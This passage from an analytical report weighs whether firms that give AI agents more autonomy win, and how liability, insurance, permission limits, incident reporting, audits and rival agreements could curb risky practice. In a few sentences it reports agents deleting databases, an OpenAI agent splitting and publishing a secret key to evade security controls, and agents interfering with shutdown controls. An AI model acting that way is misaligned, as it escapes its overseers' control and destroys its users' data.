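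Jitterbit's *Running Fast to Get to the Middle* (2026) comes closest to claiming that risk pays. It says that American companies' "higher-risk profile" has brought them the highest financial returns in the world, while British firms have cut project risk to nearly zero and earn less. Jitterbit sells automation software, so it benefits when firms automate more. The paper also compares countries, whose firms and markets differ in size, and it uses "risk" to describe whole projects rather than what an agent may do alone. No published study appears to link how much autonomy firms give their agents to whether those firms grow or fail.

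### Whether the predicted pattern has appeared

The known gains aren't especially skewed toward a few firms. Klarna's savings were a modest share of its revenue, while Bun and Fin produced software faster. No firm has yet dominated its industry by letting agents act without approval. A very large winner would be hard to overlook, so its absence is mild evidence against the winner-take-most argument. But it is early, and a firm that was pulling ahead might want to keep its methods secret.

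Nor did the known accidents end any of the firms. SaaStr, PocketOS, Amazon and Klarna all continued. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a founder whose company survives is more likely to write about what happened. Even if these four were a random sample, four survivals out of four would be compatible with a fatality rate as high as 53%, by the usual statistical standard:

(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

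Two of the four also survived partly because someone had kept a copy of the data. If a small firm loses its database to an agent once a year and its backups work nine times in ten, it still has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a permanent loss.

Firms tightened controls after an accident more consistently than they failed or succeeded. Amazon added a second reviewer for access to live systems, and Klarna added people. In the two deletion cases, the suppliers made the biggest documented changes. When Replit separates its databases or Railway delays deletions, all the supplier's customers get the safer version, including those who never heard about the accident. This can spread a lesson much faster than if each firm had to learn it separately.

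However, the lesson does not seem to have spread beyond Replit's own product. In December 2025, five months after Replit's accident, a photographer asked Google's Antigravity agent to sort some files, and it reportedly deleted the entire contents of a hard drive, according to ICAEW. PocketOS lost its database four months after that. The basic problem, as in Lemkin's case, was that an agent doing development work could reach live data. Replit's accident was famous among programmers, and Crane believed he had protection.

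Firms also kept using agents after tightening how they used them. Crane said he would keep using AI every day, and Klarna's assistant took on more work after the company began recruiting people. Firms seem to respond to an accident by closing the gap that caused it. This supports the view that firms learn from failure, but it leaves them exposed to other kinds of accidents.

### The missing study

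Every published case was published because something had already gone badly or well. To avoid this selection bias, researchers would have to choose the firms before knowing how they fared. They might take every company that bought an agent from a few large suppliers in a given month, along with similar companies that didn't, and follow them for years.

The researchers should check each firm's systems every month to see what its agents are permitted to do, instead of asking managers, who may know as little as Lemkin and Crane did about what their agents can reach. They should also record accidents that firms recovered from, since these are far more common than accidents that put a firm out of business and reveal the same weaknesses. Some entries would need correcting later because incidents can go undetected for months, as one of the AI laboratories' own did in 2026, according to TechTarget's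 *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

The number of firms they need depends heavily on which result they want to compare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two equally large groups at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares of bold and cautious firms that experience the event. If 5% of bold firms and 1% of cautious firms have a serious incident in a year, about 280 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A single large supplier could probably make this comparison among its own customers.

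Business failures are much harder to study, because many firms close for reasons unrelated to AI. If 10% of cautious firms close each year and 11% of bold firms do, the researchers would need about 14,750 firms in each group to detect the difference. They would probably have to link suppliers' records to a national register of companies.

Rare winners are also easy to miss. If one bold firm in a thousand makes an enormous gain, a group of 280 bold firms has only a 24% chance of including one. A study would need about 3,000 bold firms to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and several times as many to estimate how often such winners occur. A small study could therefore show convincingly that boldness causes accidents and still miss the successful firm that other firms later copy.

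A lottery like the one for Washington's marijuana shops could separate the effect of boldness from the effects of skill and money. A supplier could randomly give some new customers an agent that asks by default before each reversible action, and give others one that doesn't. Customers could still change the setting, but Lemkin's experience suggests that many wouldn't, so the two groups would differ mainly in how much their agents could do alone.

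## What would stop risky practice from spreading

A firm that has had an accident usually fixes the fault that caused it, but other firms can go on making the same mistake. Governments, insurers and trade groups can influence those firms in several ways, each of which weakens one premise of the argument that risky adopters win and others copy them.

| Remedy | Premise it weakens | Main objection |
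|---|---|---|
| Payment for harm, through liability or insurance | Outsiders bear part of the harm | It discourages useful experiments |
| Limits on permissions and reversible actions | Removing supervision widens the spread of results | They slow the agent down |
| Incident reporting | Firms copy the successes they see | Firms that report invite lawsuits |
| Audits and official guidance | A firm saves money by supervising less | They cost small firms the most |
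| Agreements among rivals | A firm that supervises less gains on its rivals | They can hide a cartel |

None of these remedies reduces the reward for being first. Reducing it would take competition policy, such as rules that let customers move their data and agents cheaply from one supplier to another.

### Making bold firms pay

In the 100-firm example, a bold firm ends at 0.98 on average and a cautious one at 1.10, counting only what the owners get. Suppose each bold failure also costs outsiders 0.5, perhaps because customers' card details leak. Nine bold firms in ten fail, so the expected harm is 0.45 per bold firm.

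A court can order a failed firm to pay the full 0.5, but the firm has only 0.2 left. Averaged over all bold firms, the firm pays 0.18 and outsiders bear the other 0.27. The government could instead charge the owners of every bold firm 0.45 in advance, on top of the capital they put into the business. That would lower the owners' average result from 0.98 to 0.53.

Damages after a failure and a charge in advance can lead an owner to opposite decisions. If a success brought the firm to 12 instead of 8, boldness would average 1.38 for the owner. Damages would lower this to 1.20, which still beats caution. A charge in advance would lower it to 0.93, which is what boldness is worth after deducting all the harm to outsiders, and she would choose caution.

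The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and does too much dangerous activity. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.3 and prevents all the harm to outsiders, which averages 0.45. The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, but it would save the firm only 0.18, less than it costs. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance, since a fair premium of 0.45 would replace a liability that costs it 0.18.

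Now suppose that a success brings a firm to 8 again and that first place carries a prize of 12 times a firm's starting value. If owners care only about their average result, including the prize, the three rules work out as follows:

| Payment for harm | Average bold result before the prize | Firms that turn bold | Expected harm to outsiders, before compensation | Chance that a bold firm finishes first |
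|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 99 | 44.6 | Over 99.9% |
| Damages after a failure | 0.80 | 38 | 17.1 | 98% |
| Charge in advance | 0.53 | 16 | 7.2 | 81% |

The charge deters most of the bold firms and prevents most of the harm. But a bold firm that succeeds still has 7.55 after paying it, and easily beats every cautious rival. The charge therefore influences owners and investors who look at average results, but it does much less to discourage imitation, because the most visible firm in the trade will usually still be a bold one.

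Critics object that the charge would also stop useful experiments. Even without the charge, the first of the 40 shops to try a new practice lost $25,000 on average. Suppose a failed trial also does $100,000 of damage to customers. If the shop has to pay for that damage, its expected loss rises to $100,000. The trial is still worth $1,850,000 to everyone combined, but the shop that runs it earns almost nothing from what is learned.

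The regulator also has to estimate the charge with little data on rare disasters. If it sets the charge at 0.05 when the correct figure is 0.45, bold firms will pay only a ninth of what they should for the risk they create.

### What the law covers so far

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a firm that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that added this section, found no defendant that had succeeded with this argument but described one that had tried. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that didn't exist, and the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger $812.02.

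TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might keep defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI, even evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The final law lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that developers have a reason to be careful only if they expect to pay, and pointed out that an AI has no bank account. The law keeps firms from escaping liability but doesn't make them liable for anything new, because victims still have to prove their case.

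The European Union has done more for some victims. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so.

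Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it doesn't make sellers pay for lost money. A family whose photographs are deleted by an agent may be able to claim, but a company that loses its database, as PocketOS did, can't, and neither can a shopper whose refund an agent wrongly refuses. *Agents IA* adds that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

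The directive also applies mainly to firms that supply agents. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists manufacturers, importers, firms that sell a product under their own brand and firms that substantially modify one. A shop that only switches off approvals probably isn't any of these. The directive should therefore encourage suppliers to sell agents with safer default settings, but it gives the shop little reason to keep a person approving the agent's actions. Victims can still sue the shop under national rules on contracts or negligence, which EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves in place.

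Free open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. This may well protect the creator of a tool like OpenClaw, though a company that builds the tool into a paid product can be liable. Agents that a developer is still testing also seem to fall outside the directive, because they are not yet on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the argument over who should pay for harm during testing. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and lawmakers disagree about whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

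Italy has acted on its own with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. The decree lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and lets victims claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. The direct claim helps when a firm can't pay damages, but only if the firm bought insurance. The decree also makes it a crime to omit required safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system when this endangers people. A criminal penalty doesn't compensate victims, but it can deter the manager of a firm that has no money left to lose.

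These laws are arriving slowly. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had taken significant steps towards implementing the directive by late October, while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft law five days before the deadline. The old rules will also still cover older products for about ten years.

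### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can work much like an upfront charge, because the firm pays a premium before anything goes wrong. The insurer can also pay victims after the firm has run out of money.

Whether insurance makes a firm more careful depends on what the insurer knows about the firm and whose losses the policy covers. Suppose the refund desk insures its own half of the $5 million disaster. This costs the insurer an average of $125,000 a year for a shop without approvals and nothing for a cautious one. If the insurer charges each shop its expected cost, dropping approvals still gains a shop $65,000 a year. If the insurer can't tell the shops apart and charges them the same, the gain is $190,000. But if the law requires the policy to cover the customers' half too, and the premium reflects each shop's settings, a shop without approvals pays $250,000 a year, so dropping approvals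 loses it $60,000.

Boiler insurance is the classic example of insurers inspecting what they insure. Businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, the year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed well over 1,000 people. Hartford lost money if its inspectors missed a crack, unlike the early steamboat inspectors, who were paid the same fee by the boat's owner however carefully they looked.

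Inspection by insurers wasn't enough by itself. Massachusetts adopted statewide boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. It is also hard to tell how many explosions the insurers prevented, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance.

Boilers are easier to insure than agents, partly because they deteriorate slowly. An insurer can learn a lot from an annual boiler inspection, but a supplier can change the model behind an agent overnight. Boilers also explode independently of one another, while an error in one model can cause losses for many customers at once. In Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an executive of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

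Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has written three clauses that exclude various generative AI claims from general liability policies. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that American insurers have increasingly applied to state regulators to use these clauses (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026), but in July nobody knew how many would use them. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Customers may resist such clauses, since almost every business now uses AI in some way.

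Older insurance policies often covered AI accidents without mentioning AI, so a bold firm could pay the same premium as a cautious one. Excluding AI accidents from coverage ends this subsidy and should make a firm that can pay damages more careful. It has less effect on a firm that couldn't pay them anyway, and it may leave that firm's victims without compensation.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. But their policies are usually written for break-ins, so if an agent deletes records with a password its owner gave it, the deletion may not count as an attack. The limits for AI claims can also be low. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

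New insurance policies explicitly cover AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one that pays when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. One of Cowbell's examples is an accounts agent that misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders. Cowbell also assesses how much authority a firm's AI tools have and how the firm monitors them, so it could charge more to firms that take more risks. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

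Armilla, a specialist insurer, already works somewhat like Hartford. It tests a client's AI models for weaknesses before covering them, and it declines some uses, such as medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla AI (2026) says its policies pay up to $25 million per organisation. If governments made such cover compulsory, an insurer's refusal would work as a ban, and a small firm with an unusual but useful idea might find no insurer. None of these insurers appears to have published evidence that its clients have fewer accidents.

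### A simulated insurance market

The most detailed attempt to predict what insurance would do is the August 2026 simulation by Yuan and colleagues. A language model decided whether each of 300 imaginary firms would use AI and buy insurance over 300 days. To generate the losses, an agent carried out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in a sealed workspace. An automatic checker recorded its mistakes, and a formula converted them into money. Yuan and colleagues ran the market three times with insurance and three times without:

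| Average result at the end | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital, starting from 100 | 101.9 | 103.9 |

The insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims. Yuan and colleagues ran 14 further comparisons, varying the price of insurance, the size of losses and other assumptions. Insurance increased both AI use and total capital in all 14. It reduced bankruptcies in 13 and made no difference in the other, where insurance was expensive.

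The drop in bankruptcies depended heavily on how the imaginary firms made decisions. When fixed rules replaced the language model in the same insured market, only 41% of firms had insurance at the end, compared with 82% with the language model. An average of 4.67 firms went bankrupt, slightly more than in the main version without insurance.

The simulation also leaves out ways insurance could encourage recklessness. In the model, insured firms don't become less careful, and risky firms aren't especially likely to buy cover. The model also has no faults that hit many firms at once and no delays in paying valid claims. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their measure of total capital counts only firms, AI vendors and insurers, so harm to customers doesn't reduce it.

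In the simulation, insurance made more firms use AI because it made accidents less frightening. This is the most reliable result, and it is awkward for anyone hoping to slow the spread of risky practice. Wider use is good if insurers insist on safeguards, but the simulated insurers had no influence on how safely a firm used its agents.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Payment for harm gives a firm a reason to prevent accidents, while a limit on permissions makes the accident smaller whatever the firm's reasons. Suppose the refund desk drops approvals but holds every payment for a day, so that staff can cancel a bad batch. Customers like the service less, and the shop's gain in a normal year falls from $200,000 to $150,000. If the delay also cuts the disaster from $5 million to $1 million, the average result for the shop and its customers together is:

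0.95 × $150,000 − 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $92,500

The delay turns a bet that would lose $60,000 into a good one, and the shop still doesn't need anyone to approve each refund. But a delay can't help with harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of customer records. To prevent a leak, the shop has to deny the agent's account access to those records.

Limits also make liability work better, because they leave a failed firm more able to pay for the harm it causes. In the 100-firm example, suppose limits leave a failed firm with 0.7 instead of 0.2, cut the harm it does to outsiders from 0.5 to 0.1, and reduce the payoff for success from 8 to 6. A failed firm can then pay for the harm in full. Firms that take the risk average 1.23 before paying for harm and 1.14 after, both more than a cautious firm gets.

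A firm that wants to come first may still refuse the limits. If ten bold firms accept them and ten don't, the winner is one of the ten without limits 65% of the time and one of the ten with limits 23% of the time. Where rank matters much, firms may adopt limits only if their rivals have to as well.

The limits also have to be outside the agent's control. The research company IDC, quoted by ITWeb, warns that any model can get around controls that are part of its context, the text it works from. An OpenAI agent split a secret access key into pieces to evade security controls, then published it on a public website. Nvidia has launched a platform that monitors agents from outside and stops them when they exceed their permissions. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so it gains if companies feel safe enough to use more agents.

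Suppliers can spread limits most easily, as Railway did with its delay on deletions. Users are likely to resist most, because a limit that stops a disaster once in twenty years may interrupt useful work every week. Many will switch it off if they can do so quickly.

### Reporting accidents that nobody else saw

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

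Two years later, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports helped.

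The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is a start on recording incidents involving AI agents. It had recorded 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deleted databases, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. These are a small part of the total, since OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

A partial record of failures may not correct what imitators believe. In the earlier undersampling example, boldness seemed to earn 2.15 on average because 60 of the 90 failures were missing. If a reporting scheme recovered half of those 60, the visible average would still be 1.31, well above the 1.10 for caution. The scheme would have to recover at least 47 of them before boldness looked worse than caution.

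Counting how many firms use each practice would be easier, because no firm would have to admit to anything. Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate because they know how many flights take place. A supplier of agents could likewise publish how many customers let its agents pay or delete without approval, and how many of those customers later restored approvals.

Reporting also conflicts with liability. If every failure may cost a firm 0.5 in damages, its lawyers will tell it to say as little as possible. Aviation reduced this problem by keeping reports confidential and offering limited protection from penalties, but victims need names and evidence to claim compensation. A workable compromise would keep reports of near misses confidential while leaving firms liable for accidents that hurt people. Firms would probably still describe some accidents as near misses.

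### Audits and official guidance

Audits make it harder for a firm to secretly save money by neglecting to supervise its AI agents. Illinois takes this approach in its bill SB 315. An auditor could check which accounts an agent can reach, then send it fake invoices to see whether it pays them.

How well audits work depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level. The researchers gave some factories randomly chosen auditors who were paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted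 less.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) deals with the conflict of interest differently, by combining a safety standard, independent audits that try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, and insurance priced according to the audit results (Fortune, 2025). A company that pays for accidents has good reason to want strict audits. But it also has a reason to pass enough clients to keep its sales up, so outsiders should still check its results.

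Audits favour large firms. A $50,000 annual audit would take most of the $65,000 that the refund desk gains by dropping approvals. A chain with 50 times the business might gain $3.25 million, and the same audit would take about 1.5% of that. A small shop may keep its clerks while the chain automates, even though the chain could do far more damage. A regulator could exempt agents that control little money or data, but firms might then split the work among more agents to keep each one below the threshold.

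An audit also covers an agent's access on only a single day, and someone can give the agent a new password the next morning. Continuous logs of what each agent is allowed to do would help more, but they would also give the auditor access to a lot of confidential information.

Guidance is easier to introduce but weaker. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued guidance on AI agents. Firms can ignore it, and a firm that knowingly takes a risk will not learn much from it. Its main effect may come through courts and insurers. A victim can ask in court why a firm disregarded a well-known recommendation, and before offering cover, an insurer can ask whether the firm followed it.

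### Agreements among rivals

Firms that would all prefer to keep approvals could agree to keep them. At the refund desk, a shop gains $65,000 a year if it alone drops approvals, but loses $135,000 a year if all its rivals drop them too. If the agreement collapses as soon as rivals discover that a shop has cheated, then at a discount rate of 10%, cheating is profitable only if the shop can hide it for about 12 years.

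An agreement would be harder to sustain in practice than in the calculation. Nobody outside a shop can see its agent's settings, and the other shops might tolerate one cheat rather than start a price war. A new shop that never signed the agreement could also undercut them all. Agreements are therefore most likely to last among a few firms that can inspect one another.

American nuclear utilities kept risky practice from spreading after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, although government regulators had also become stricter. The utilities believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants.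 Most of them also sold electricity in separate territories, so a careful utility didn't lose customers to a careless one. Neither condition holds for shops, and only the first might hold for AI developers.

Competition law is another obstacle to companies agreeing to go slowly, and for good reason, because such agreements can protect them from having to improve. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Citing safety doesn't automatically make an agreement legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against it, because a trade group can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

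A joint promise by AI developers to delay their next models would probably raise the same question, even if the developers were sincere. A government could remove the doubt by imposing the delay itself or by granting an exemption. But ITWeb reports that President Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation" in favour of a voluntary framework. Even a national exemption would not bind developers in other countries.

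Rivals have more freedom to cooperate on learning. The first of the 40 shops to try a new practice expected to lose $100,000 once it had to pay for harm to customers. If each of the other 39 contributed about $2,600, it would break even, and all of them would see the results before deciding whether to adopt the practice. Each shop would still choose its own prices and settings, so competition authorities would have less reason to object. Persuading all 39 to pay would be hard, because each could keep its $2,600 and hear about the results anyway.
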